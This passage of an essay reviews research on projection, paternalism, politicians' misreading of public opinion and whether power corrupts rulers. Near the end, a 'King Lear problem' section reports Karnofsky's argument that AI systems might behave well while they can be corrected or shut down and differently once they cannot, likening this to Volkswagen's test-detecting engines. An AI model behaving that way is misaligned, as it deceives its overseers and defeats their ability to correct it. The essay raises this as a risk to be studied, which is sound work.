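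But both surveys compare what people say about themselves with what they guess about others, and people may describe themselves too favourably, as many of the American professors did about answering students' emails. If many of the 69% would not actually pay, the guess of 43% may be more accurate than it looks.

Students in Stanley, Zhang and Lewis's *Inferring Hidden Motives* made the opposite error and underestimated how selfish others were. The 73 students played repeated games in groups of four to eight. In each round, one player chose between two ways of allocating points to herself and a partner, and the partner predicted her choice. From these decisions, the researchers estimated the weights each player gave to her own points and her partner's, and the weights she expected others to give before she had seen them play. The students expected others to put a weight of 0.46 on their own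 points and 0.15 on their partner's, but the actual averages were 0.68 and 0.05.

The participants were undergraduates playing for points rather than money, so the result doesn't refute the surveys. But it suggests that whether people seem too cynical depends on whether researchers compare their guesses with what others say or what others do.

### A study that found no projection

Because Stanley and colleagues measured each student's preferences and expectations separately, they could also test for projection, which would lead generous students to expect more generosity from others than selfish students did. The correlation between the students' own concern for their partner's points and the concern they expected from others was 0.03, and the equivalent correlation for self-interest was 0.06. The researchers tested six other features of the students' choices, such as their dislike of being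 ahead or behind, and found no significant correlation for any.

This is the clearest recent result against the false consensus effect, but it is weak evidence that people don't project. With 73 participants, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.32. The measured correlation of 0.03 is compatible with anything from about −0.20 to 0.26, so the study could easily have missed modest projection. The measurements were also noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero. When the researchers simulated players with known preferences, their method recovered self-interest and concern for others well (correlations of 0.83 and 0.86 with the true values) but did much worse on some other features.

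The tasks also differed. Ross and colleagues' students estimated the behaviour of a whole population and never learned whether they were right, whereas the players in the games predicted one identifiable person at a time and then saw that person's choice. Stanley and colleagues tried to estimate what each player believed before any feedback, but had to infer it from predictions made while the player was learning. Even if people project less when they deal with particular individuals and immediately find out that they were wrong, this offers little reassurance about rulers, who rarely do either.

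### When projection helps

Projection works for most people because most people are in the majority on most questions. Suppose a share *p* of the population prefers one of two options, and a randomly chosen member predicts that a stranger will share her preference. She is right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 58% when opinion divides 70 to 30, and 82% when it divides 90 to 10. It is never below 50%, so projecting is on average at least as accurate as tossing a coin.

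Krueger and Clement found this benefit in a study of 40 personality statements. Students' estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true figures, and it fell to almost nothing once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers, so projecting accounted for nearly all of the little accuracy they had.

However, this average combines very different results for typical and unusual people. With a 70 to 30 split, people in the majority who project are right about 70% of strangers, while people in the minority who project are right about only 30%. An unusual person would be right more often if she tossed a coin, and more often still if she predicted the opposite of what she wants, but to do that she would have to know that she is unusual. Krueger and Clement's students apparently did not know this about themselves, since those whose answers differed most from the population's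 projected just as much as the rest.

Like a minority of the families, the official would choose the mill. Rulers are generally unlike the random person in Dawes's calculation, because they are usually richer, older and more ambitious than the people they govern. Someone who was glad to leave school and then rose to high office is rare even among those who left. Studies of political elites and of paternalism have also found projection. The more a decision concerns people who live differently from the ruler, the less she can learn about their preferences from her own.

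A ruler also has less excuse than a private person for projecting her own preferences onto others, because she can ask people what they want. If she has honest answers from a random sample of 1,000 families, then by Dawes's calculation her own preference should move her estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. She should ask the families what they want for themselves, since their guesses about their neighbours may be as wrong as hers. Honest answers can be hard to get, because people who fear her may say they want whatever she has already decided to give them.

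## What people do when they decide for others

A wrong belief about what other people want does little harm until somebody with authority acts on it. The official's mistake about the families mattered because she could sign an order that bound them. Economists have run experiments in which volunteers make decisions for others, and political scientists have tested how well politicians, lobbyists and foreign policy experts know what the public wants.

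### Withholding an option

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had each of 303 "choice architects" at a laboratory in Cologne decide which options a later participant, the "chooser", would have. Every option combined a payment on the day with another six months later, and taking more money early meant getting less in total. The table shows one menu and how often the architects withheld each option.

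| Option | On the day | Six months later | Total | Architects who withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 | 5% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | €11 | 15% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 | 31% |

The architects had to leave at least one option but could leave all three, and their own pay did not depend on what they did. An architect who thought €4 on the day was a bad idea could write the chooser a message, or click a button that put a red asterisk beside the option with a note that an earlier participant advised against it, so nobody needed to withhold an option to express an opinion. Withholding an option also could not spare the chooser any effort or temptation, because he ranked all three without knowing which were available and then received the available option he had ranked highest.

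Across four menus like this one, 38% of the architects never withheld anything. Another 45% withheld options only from the impatient end, which set a minimum level of patience, and 4% withheld options only from the patient end. The architects withheld an option about three percentage points more often for each extra euro the chooser would lose by taking it.

Withholding an option is paternalism only if the person doing it believes that it helps the chooser, and most of the architects apparently believed this. In 65% of the cases where they restricted a menu, they said the chooser was better off with the shorter one, though in about a quarter they said he was worse off. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." Another, who withheld nothing, wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

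Ambuehl and colleagues tested whether the architects simply enjoyed being in control. They ran a version in which both payments came on the same day, one in euros and the other in an experimental currency whose exchange rate only the chooser knew. The architect had as much control as before but no reason to think the chooser's preferences foolish. The share of rounds in which architects restricted the menu and called the restriction helpful fell from 26% to 12%.

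Economists often defend such restrictions as a cure for present bias, the pull of a reward that is available immediately. If the architects were trying to correct present bias, they should have restricted choosers less when the researchers delayed every payment by a week, since no money was then available immediately. The architects expected choosers to be more patient in this version but restricted them no less. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself. They did take some account of the chooser's own view, since they were stricter with impatient choosers who said they often regretted their decisions than with those who were happy to be impatient.

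### Projecting mistakes and projecting ideals

Ambuehl and colleagues suspected that an architect who knows almost nothing about a chooser gets her idea of what is good for him from herself. They describe a person's choice as *c* = *u* − *m*, where *u* is the ideal choice for that person and *m* is the mistake, or how far the person falls short of the ideal. Higher numbers mean more patience. Two people might both choose 4, one because her ideal is 4 and the other because her ideal is 9 and she falls short by 5.

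A choice architect may project her mistakes onto choosers, assuming that they fall short as she does. If she always takes the immediate €4 and wishes she didn't, she will keep them from taking it. She may instead project her ideals, assuming that choosers share them or ought to. If she thinks waiting is right, she will make them wait.

The two kinds of projection predict opposite correlations. People who choose patiently for themselves probably have more patient ideals and make smaller mistakes. So if architects project their mistakes, the impatient ones should be the strictest, because they see the most weakness to guard against. If they project their ideals, the patient ones should be the strictest. A planner who relied on accurate statistics about choosers would show no correlation either way. (The reasoning would fail if the people with the most patient ideals also tended to fall much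 further short of them.)

A few days before the laboratory session, the architects had made choices for themselves online, for example between €8 on the day of the session and €10 some months after it. Patient architects were no more likely than impatient ones to restrict others' choices. But among those who did, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did, when the largest possible difference was €5. The architects were therefore projecting their own ideals onto the choosers.

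The architects who never withheld an option had similar opinions to the rest and differed only in their willingness to impose them. When the researchers made everyone pick a single option for the chooser, patient architects picked patient options whether or not they were among those who intervened.

The same pattern appeared in the participants' views on real policies. Ambuehl and colleagues asked them, as residents of Germany, whether Switzerland should tax alcohol, tobacco and sugary drinks more heavily. Frequent binge drinkers were less likely to support the alcohol tax, and smokers the tobacco tax. If people projected their mistakes, those who drank too much should have wanted to protect the Swiss from doing the same. In a follow-up with American participants, which allowed for their beliefs about whether each policy would work, the researchers still found ideal projection for alcohol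 taxes and compulsory retirement saving, but no clear evidence of it for sugary drinks taxes or limits on short-term loans.

An architect may project her ideal onto choosers because she thinks they share it or because she thinks they ought to. In the first case, she may be misjudging their values. In the second, she could know exactly what they want and still overrule them, and any error she makes would then be a moral one. The correlation is the same in both cases.

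### Limits that seem to affect nobody

Ambuehl and colleagues tested whether the architects were mistaken about the choosers. They asked the architects to predict what ten earlier participants had chosen from the full menus, and paid some architects for accuracy. The predictions again showed a false consensus effect, as the least patient architects expected people to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient architects did.

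This led the strictest architects to underestimate how many people they were constraining. A patient architect who bans the €4 option assumes that hardly anyone would have taken it, while an impatient architect sets a looser limit but expects it to constrain more people. Strict and lenient architects therefore expected their limits to constrain about the same share of choosers, 9.5% on average, but the strict limits actually constrained more. Among architects who restricted choosers, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would constrain, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

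Most architects made the opposite error. Their limits would have restricted only 5.6% of choosers on average, because people were more patient than the architects expected. The researchers warn against giving this much weight, since people who have to divide ten participants among three options tend to spread them too evenly. So the strictest architects are the most likely to think their rules milder than they are, but there is no sign that restrictors in general do. Telling architects how people had chosen did not reduce the bias.

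If an official believes that most families would send a fourteen-year-old to the mill anyway, ordering them to do it seems to her like a formality. She has no reason to look for the people the order hurts, because she doesn't think there are many.

### When people don't know what they are choosing

Rulers often justify a restriction by saying that people don't understand the choice. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) asked choice architects either to let a chooser pick between a lottery and a safe sum or to impose one of the two. The architects knew the lottery's odds, and he varied how much the choosers knew about them. Architects intervened over 60% less often when choosers fully knew the odds.

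Grossmann explains this with a simple model. The architect values an outcome at φ if she prefers it, plus 1 − φ if the chooser prefers it, so φ is the weight she gives her own taste. A proportion π of choosers have the same preference as she does. If choosers never make mistakes, leaving them free is worth π + (1 − π)(1 − φ) to her on average, and imposing her favourite is worth π + (1 − π)φ. Freedom is better whenever φ is less than a half, so she would restrict well-informed people only if she cared more about her own taste than about theirs.

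The calculation changes when choosers make mistakes. Suppose that 80% of choosers share the architect's preference and that each chooser picks the wrong option with probability *e*. If she gives her own taste no weight, she should still impose her favourite once *e* is above 20%, because imposing it satisfies 80% of people and letting them choose satisfies fewer. If she gives her own taste a weight of a quarter, the threshold drops to about 11%. So a small bias in a ruler is more dangerous when the people she rules are badly informed.

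It also gives her a motive to keep people uninformed, at least if she expects their ignorance to lead them to the option she likes. Grossmann let some architects decide whether choosers would learn the odds. Most chose to inform them. The minority who did not were more likely to intervene, and they tended to believe that choosers' mistakes would favour the architect's preferred option. Only about 3% of participants seemed to withhold information strategically to justify an intervention, but the participants had nothing at stake.

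Grossmann's second experiment qualifies the finding about projected ideals. Some architects learned which option the chooser preferred, and they gave that preference about as much weight as their own. They also favoured the safe option more than either preference explained. When both architect and chooser preferred the safe sum, the architect imposed it in 79.6% of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, she imposed the lottery in only 52.2%. Grossmann suggests that some options seem uncontroversial to impose, perhaps because nobody can regret them afterwards. People deciding for others may be more cautious than they or the others would like, so knowing what a ruler would choose for herself isn't enough to predict what she will impose.

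### Politicians and their voters

Elected politicians have a stronger reason than laboratory participants to find out what people want, since they can lose office if they get it wrong. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. In the 2014 survey, 1,803 of them estimated what percentage of people in their district agreed with various policies. The researchers compared these estimates with the answers of local people in a national survey of 56,200 Americans.

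| Policy | Support in the average district | Democrats' estimate | Republicans' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 53% | 42% |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57% | 44% | 31% |
| Legal same-sex marriage | 57% | 55% | 41% |
| Police questioning of anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 47% | 55% |

Projection explains part of this pattern. Republican politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than Democratic politicians did, even when the two were running in the same district and at least one had to be wrong. But projection can't explain why Democrats also overestimated support for conservative positions, which most of them opposed.

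Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians listen too much to the people who contact them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of Congress, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. Gun owners were nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact elected officials, and gun owners who belonged to the National Rifle Association were nearly four times as likely. This would help explain why politicians made their largest error about background checks, but the evidence is correlational, and the contact data are about Congress rather than state legislatures.

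The politicians' estimates rose and fell with opinion in their districts but were too conservative almost everywhere. The bias was about as large in closely contested districts as elsewhere, though politicians there had the most to gain from accuracy. Most politicians had commissioned no polls, and those who had commissioned more were not noticeably more accurate. Only about a fifth of the politicians contacted for the survey responded, but their districts were much like the rest.

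### People who govern without standing for election

Many of a country's rulers are unelected. In *The people think what I think*, Furnas and LaPira (2024) surveyed lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and others who influence American policy, and compared their estimates of public opinion with a survey of likely voters. Strong supporters of a policy overestimated its popularity by about ten percentage points, and strong opponents underestimated it by about as much. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), Furnas said that he and LaPira had looked for groups that did better, but found the same bias across occupations, among strong and weak partisans, and among people whose jobs required them to keep their politics to themselves.

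Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, reproduced the main results from the original data. The findings largely held when they tried other statistical models and replaced the survey of voters with a separate national survey from the same time.

Unlike the politicians, these unelected elites did not overestimate how conservative the public was overall. Furnas suggests that this is because they hear less from the public than politicians do. The people who call politicians and attend their meetings tend to be older and better off, and often more conservative, so a lobbyist or judge who never meets them would avoid that bias but still have her own. He also notes that most of the ten policies in his survey were associated with the Democrats, which may explain some of the difference.

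### What corrects a politician's picture of the public

Projection and one-sided contact call for different remedies, so it matters how much each contributes. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, used surveys in which Swedish members of parliament said whether most of their own party's voters supported particular policies. The surveys ran from 1985 to 2006 and covered 24 policies. More than 90% of members answered each time, and their answers were right 73% of the time.

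Their accuracy depended heavily on their own opinions. In Pereira's model, a typical member who agreed with the majority of the party's voters had a 90% chance of identifying the majority view, but one who disagreed had only a 52% chance. If members had always assumed that voters agreed with them, these figures would have been 100% and 0%. The Swedes' figures are what we would expect if they made that assumption in 38% of cases and were right 84% of the time in the rest.

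The members also gave extra weight to privileged voters. When white-collar supporters of a party disagreed with the majority of its voters, members were 12 points less likely to identify the majority view. Disagreement from poorer or less educated groups had no such effect. The drop was about 18 points for members who never met blue-collar unions but less than 12 for those who met them once or twice a month. When urban voters disagreed with the majority, the drop was also smaller for members with a rural background. These comparisons can't prove that meeting different people improved anyone's judgement, since members choose whom to meet.

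Pereira then ran an experiment on 2,917 local officials in Switzerland, two weeks before referendums in November 2018. One proposal would have put the Swiss constitution above international treaties, and the other would have subsidised farmers who let their cows keep their horns. The officials predicted how their municipality would vote, so he could compare their predictions with the results. Before predicting, one group estimated how many residents were, for example, foreign-born citizens or supporters of a particular party, and then saw the official figures. Another group did the same and also read a warning that people tend to project their own views onto others.

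The figures alone made officials 6.4 points more likely to predict the majority correctly on the constitutional question. The gain on the question about cows was about 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The warning reduced projection, unlike those Krueger and Clement gave their students, but it did not make officials more accurate. Pereira suggests this was because about two thirds of the officials agreed with their local majority, so projection gave them the right answer.

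### When leaders expect disagreement

The strongest evidence that projection is not always the main problem comes from foreign policy. Political scientists working with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation, compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024. The surveys covered 13,687 members of the American public and 4,852 foreign policy leaders from government, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. The leaders estimated public support for 24 positions, such as sending weapons to Ukraine or reducing the US commitment to NATO.

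The leaders' estimates of public opinion were badly wrong. The correlation between their average estimates and actual support was only 0.06, whereas comparable studies of domestic policy found correlations between 0.58 and 0.97. They came close on just one question, about using force to protect the oil supply. In nearly all their errors, they thought the public more isolationist (less willing to involve the country in the world's affairs) than it was. On average, 80% of leaders underestimated support for each internationalist position, and 93% overestimated support for each isolationist one.

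Leaders who supported free trade or foreign alliances gave higher estimates of public support for these policies than leaders who opposed them, so there was some projection. But both groups guessed too low, whereas supporters would have guessed too high if projection had been the main cause. The researchers explain this with a theory from social psychology, which holds that people project onto those they see as similar to themselves and stereotype those they see as different. Foreign policy experts tend to think of the public as uninformed and inward-looking, so they expect disagreement. Many of them would have guessed more accurately by assuming that the public agreed with them.

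The 2018 surveys included an experiment that tested the explanation more directly. Leaders and members of the public read about an African country that had invaded a weaker neighbour and was killing civilians. Half read that NATO supported military action to push the invaders out, and half read that NATO opposed it. NATO's support raised the public's willingness to send American forces by 19 points, but leaders' estimates of public support rose by only 4. When NATO supported the action, leaders underestimated its popularity by 43 points.

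Leaders who thought the public was more isolationist in general made larger errors about this case. Experience in government and choice of news sources made no consistent difference, and the most highly educated leaders did worst. Members of the public also underestimated one another's support, but by about 15 points less than the leaders did. That comparison doesn't show whether power made the leaders worse judges, because nobody surveyed the same people before and after they gained influence.

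Leaders also misjudged public opinion on trade. In 2018 and 2020, at least 95% of them underestimated the share of Americans who thought that international trade was good for the economy. Leaders might defend their low estimates of support for sending troops by saying that people support a hypothetical war more readily than a real one. An experienced adviser may be allowing for the chance that someone who favours sending troops in a peacetime survey will change her mind after the first funerals. That defence doesn't apply to the trade question, which wasn't about a hypothetical event.

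For a ruler, stereotypes may be harder to correct than projection. The researchers argue that leaders trust polls less when the results conflict with what they already believe about the public, so publishing more polls may not help. Choosing a ruler who shares the people's values is not enough either, because she may agree with them without knowing it.

### Good intentions are not enough

Many of the people in these studies seem to have meant well. In Cologne, 86% of the architects gave a different chooser an extra euro when it cost them nothing, and this group was as likely as architects in general to withhold the least patient option. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single opinion poll, or a few dozen calls from constituents, changed how American legislators voted. That is encouraging about the legislators' motives, but it also means that whoever organises the calls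 can change the votes.

Correct information doesn't always change a decision maker's opinions. The Niskanen Center also interviewed Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially. When he corrected them, their policy opinions hardly changed. Perhaps they had other reasons for their views, which would be no fault in itself. But the result suggests that better surveys alone wouldn't make a mistaken ruler change policy.

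It is uncertain how much of this carries over to decisions that reshape people's lives. An architect who gives a few seconds' thought to somebody else's €15 might spend months on the school-leaving age. She might also restrict people more, to prevent a greater harm. The choosers in Cologne had no way to object, and in that respect they were more like the subjects of an unchecked ruler than like voters. The political surveys cover people with real influence, but they measure what those people believe about the public, not how they act on it. A politician may misread her voters and still vote as they would like, or read them correctly and vote against their wishes.

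There is some historical evidence that beliefs about what others want affect large decisions. After American soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993, the Clinton administration decided to withdraw from Somalia. Some scholars argue that officials assumed the public would turn against the mission, although polls already published at the time showed Americans far more willing to continue than the White House supposed. Withdrawing may have been right for other reasons, but if this account is correct, the administration misjudged the public opinion it was trying to follow.

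## How holding power changes the person who holds it

The surveys of politicians and foreign policy experts did not show whether power itself changes people. In 1887, the English historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". If he was right, power gives rulers new failings as well as magnifying those they already have, which strengthens the argument for distrust.

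### What "power corrupts" can mean

Power may have changed the official with the mills, who could have been fair-minded when she took office and stopped noticing labourers' children after ten years of deference. Or power may only have revealed what she was like, if she never cared about them but had no way of acting on her indifference as a junior clerk. Power may also have attracted the wrong person, if the people keenest to govern are the least fit to do it and her more considerate classmates became teachers.

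These explanations call for different precautions. If power reveals character, careful vetting might find a safe ruler. If it attracts bad people, it might be better to choose someone who doesn't want the job. Neither precaution is enough if power changes whoever holds it.

The records of corrupt officials can't show whether power attracts corruptible people, changes people or reveals the character they already had, because those officials both sought power and held it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues chose leaders at random. Leaders and followers then have the same character on average, so attraction can't explain a difference in their conduct. To tell whether power changes character or reveals it, researchers also have to measure people's characters beforehand. If power only reveals character, it should make selfish people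 behave worse and leave decent people much as they were.

Even a decent person may behave worse in power simply because she has more to gain by behaving badly. The clearest test of whether power changed her would therefore give her the same choice before and after she got power.

### Leaders dividing money

In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader alone decided how to divide points, worth real money, between themselves and their followers. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points to raise each follower's payment by 20, or gain 50 points by reducing the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost the followers 180. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who chose to gain at the group's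 expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Beforehand, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed the selfish option, and everyone learned the result. Each leader began with one follower. After five rounds, 72 of them received two more followers, and after another five they also received the very selfish fourth option.

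Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness in the poll, 47% of those whose power stayed low avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39% as power increased, but stayed at about 14% for leaders whose power remained low.

This is good evidence that giving people power makes them behave worse, at least in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that power changes their values. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction as

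*U*(*x*) = *L* + *lx* − *c* · max(*x* − *n*, 0),

where *L* is what she starts with, *x* is how far she favours herself, *l* is her gain per step, *n* is the furthest that others consider acceptable, and *c* is the discomfort she feels for each step beyond that. She breaks the norm if *l* is greater than *c*. The researchers suppose that *c* falls as power rises.

But breaking the norm at all might instead cause her a fixed discomfort, equivalent to losing 100 points. She would then refuse to do it for 50 points and agree for 150, even though her conscience hadn't changed. This could explain much of the second experiment's result, since most of the deterioration came when the 150-point option appeared. The earlier deterioration, when leaders had only gained followers, was too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

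In the first experiment, having three followers made leaders more selfish even though the selfish option still gained them 50 points, so a larger temptation can't explain the change. Leaders may have felt that they were doing less harm, because each follower now lost 20 points instead of 60. Bendahan and colleagues compare this to an official who steals a million from a million taxpayers and so takes only one from each. If this is why the leaders behaved worse, the ruler of a very large population could always excuse selfish choices by how little each person loses.

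Leaders who scored higher on a personality test of honesty made selfish choices less often at first, but power increased their selfishness about as much as other leaders'. This counts against the idea that power only reveals who was already dishonest, although a questionnaire may not measure how someone behaves when the stakes are higher.

The effect of power was more than twice as large among leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average as among those one standard deviation below. Mead and colleagues (2018) proposed that power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic, particularly by increasing their sense of entitlement. Testosterone also predicts social dominance, so the people most affected by power may be unusually eager to get it. If so, experiments that assign power at random would underestimate the problem among real rulers, who competed for their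 positions. But the difference was found in one sample of students and needs confirmation.

### Seeing things from someone else's position

A ruler could do harm without becoming more selfish, if power made her worse at understanding other people. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported evidence that it does in a much-cited 2006 paper, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. In one experiment, they asked 42 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. The students then read about someone who had a bad meal at a restaurant recommended by a friend, then emailed the friend to call it "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. Those who had written about having power thought the friend would find the message less sincere than the others did, as if the friend knew what they knew. The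 difference was large, at 0.77 of a standard deviation.

The original finding did not hold up when *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people from 20 universities and an online sample. Sincerity ratings averaged 3.75 among people who had written about having power and 3.80 among those who had written about lacking it, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

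In the first experiment in the same paper, Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw the letter E on their own foreheads. People who had recalled having power more often drew it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the task in person and ran a version of it online. Their American online sample showed a tendency in the predicted direction, but the others did not. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the result is compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

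Lammers, Galinsky and others suggested an explanation for such failures in 2017. They found that recalling power affected people's confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour only to the extent that the memory came to mind easily. Populations differ in how easily they recall such memories, so the method might work in one place and fail in another. That explanation may be right, but it is also a reason to put less weight on the method, because a ruler doesn't have to remember having power. An experiment that depends on how easily students remember it is a poor guide to how power affects rulers.

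### Using oneself as a guide to others

The official projected her own preferences onto the families, and Overbeck and Droutman (2013) argue in *One for All* that power encourages this. In the first of their three studies, powerful people were quicker to judge whether a trait described their group if they had earlier said it described themselves. In the second, they believed other members shared their attitudes about the group. In the third, people with more power relied more on their own mood when judging ambiguous facial expressions. Overbeck and Droutman's explanation is that leaders often have to speak for their groups and so get used to treating their own views as the group's.

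Later work supports only part of this. Toma, Yzerbyt and colleagues, in *The Power of Projection for Powerless and Powerful People* (2017), had students rate themselves on various traits, made them feel powerful or powerless, and then asked them to rate someone else. In three studies with 50, 75 and 137 students, power had no overall effect on how much students projected their own traits onto the other person, but it did affect which traits they projected. Students who felt powerful relied more on their own competence when rating the other person's, while those who felt powerless relied more on their own warmth. The researchers found the same pattern when they combined these studies with two unpublished ones. However, the samples were small, and the difference for warmth did not appear in the third study taken by itself.

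If the pattern is real, a capable ruler might set rules that only people as capable as her could cope with. She might design a benefits form that she could complete in ten minutes and assume everyone else could too. But the students knew nothing about the person they were rating, so some projection was reasonable, for the reasons Dawes gave. The studies therefore can't show whether power makes people ignore better evidence.

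### One rule for the ruler

Power could also lead a person to demand conduct from others that she doesn't expect of herself. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reported five experiments on Dutch students. In the first, 61 students recalled either having power or lacking it. Half then judged whether it was acceptable to overclaim travel expenses, and the other half rolled dice in private for lottery tickets and reported how many they had won. Those who had recalled having power were somewhat stricter about expenses but reported winning more tickets, presumably because they cheated more.

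In three further experiments, 172 students in all rated minor offences, such as speeding and not declaring extra income for tax, from 1 (unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable). The offender was either themselves or somebody else. In the tax experiment, students who had recalled having power gave their own offence an average of 7.57 and someone else's 6.63. Those who had recalled lacking power were stricter with themselves, giving their own offence 6.84 and someone else's 7.70.

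The fifth experiment suggests that the hypocrisy may come from a sense of deserving power. Students who recalled power they felt entitled to were again harder on others than on themselves, though this result was only marginally significant. Those who recalled power they felt they had no right to were harder on themselves. A ruler who is certain of her right to rule might therefore be more prone to hypocrisy than one who doubts it.

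There are good reasons to be cautious about all five experiments. In 2011, the year after the paper appeared, Stapel's university found that he had invented data for other studies. According to *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, Lammers has said that a committee cleared this paper. But the samples were small, and most of the experiments relied on recalled power or a similar cue. In two experiments, the main statistical test also implies a different number of participants from the number reported, which may only be a printing error. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019) repeated a related experiment by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel with 295 participants instead of the original 113. It reproduced part of the effect on stereotyping but not the effect on people's readiness to act. The hypocrisy findings need a large test like the one for the sarcastic email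 study.

### Does good character protect anyone?

Some psychologists think that power mostly frees people to act on their existing inclinations. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From Power to Action*, found that people with power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack. People who had recalled having power were more likely to do something about an annoying fan blowing on them. Neither act is good or bad in itself. If power has this general effect, it should make generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish.

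In 2001, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh reported that power affects people differently depending on whether they have a communal orientation and attend to what others need, or an exchange orientation and keep track of what they are owed. In one experiment, each participant sat in either a professor's chair or the visitor's chair, then divided a set of tasks with someone else. Communal people took on more of the work when they sat in the professor's chair, while exchange-oriented people left more of it to the other person.

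Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a similar difference in 2012 for moral identity, which is how central being moral is to someone's idea of who they are. Participants wrote about either an ordinary day or having power, then took points for themselves from a shared pool. After writing about an ordinary day, they took about 6.5 points whether their moral identity was strong or weak. After writing about having power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and people with a strong one about 5.5. On this evidence, power made people with a strong moral identity behave better.

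These results seem to conflict with the Swiss experiments, in which honest leaders deteriorated like everyone else. Moral identity and honesty are different traits, so both results could be right. But the Swiss leaders had real control over other people's money, and their temptations grew over time. DeCelles and colleagues' participants only recalled having power, a method that has failed in larger tests. Nobody has shown that moral identity would protect a ruler from enormous temptations, though it may protect people from small ones.

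### Evidence from real rulers

In their 2005 paper *Do Leaders Matter?*, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so if growth changes sharply afterwards, the change of leader is a likely cause. They found that leaders did affect growth, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

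This result supports the premise that power magnifies a ruler's qualities, including good ones. Some of the fastest-growing economies since the Second World War have been autocracies, and so have some of the worst performers. Singapore became rich under Lee Kuan Yew, while most people in Zaire became poorer under Mobutu Sese Seko. The economist William Easterly has warned against giving autocrats too much credit for growth that may have other causes. Even if they deserve the credit, a country's people cannot reliably know in advance which kind of autocrat they will get.

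The record rules out a simple reading of Acton, that absolute power ruins every ruler to the same degree, but it is weak evidence of whether power changed any of them. Jones and Olken compared leaders with their successors, and a successor may do better because he is a better person, because he has different advisers, or because he has had less time to get worse. Growth is also a poor measure of character, since an economy can grow quickly under a cruel ruler.

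### The King Lear problem

People who are about to give someone great power have to judge how she will behave with it from how she behaves without it. Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem in his Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. In Shakespeare's play, two of Lear's daughters flatter him until he divides his kingdom between them, then show their contempt for him.

Karnofsky argues that AI systems might behave well while people can modify them or shut them down, and differently when people no longer can. He compares them to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which the company programmed to turn on their emissions controls fully only during laboratory tests. On the road, the engines produced up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Regulators could test the cars on the road, but nobody can safely test how a person or an AI system behaves with absolute power.

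A clean record in a lesser office can be weak evidence that someone would not abuse absolute power. Suppose that half of all candidates would abuse it. In the lesser office, where others can dismiss them, 90% of the trustworthy candidates keep a clean record, and so do 80% of the future abusers, because they know that people are watching. A clean record then raises the probability that a candidate is trustworthy only from 50% to about 53%. If just 20% of the future abusers could keep a clean record, the probability would rise to about 82%. A clean record is therefore strong evidence only if future abusers find it hard to keep one, and the most dangerous of them may find it easiest.

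Someone can sincerely promise to rule well and be wrong about herself. Lear's daughters knew they were lying, but the Swiss students had no obvious reason to lie when they said how a responsible leader should act, since they didn't yet know who would lead. Most of those who then gained power broke their own standard.

Even a complete record of a ruler's life may not show whether power changed them. When Robert Mugabe became prime minister of Zimbabwe in 1980, he called for reconciliation with his former enemies. Within three years, his soldiers were killing civilians in Matabeleland, and thousands died. Power may have changed him, or he may have been waiting until he was strong enough to use force.

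### Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation

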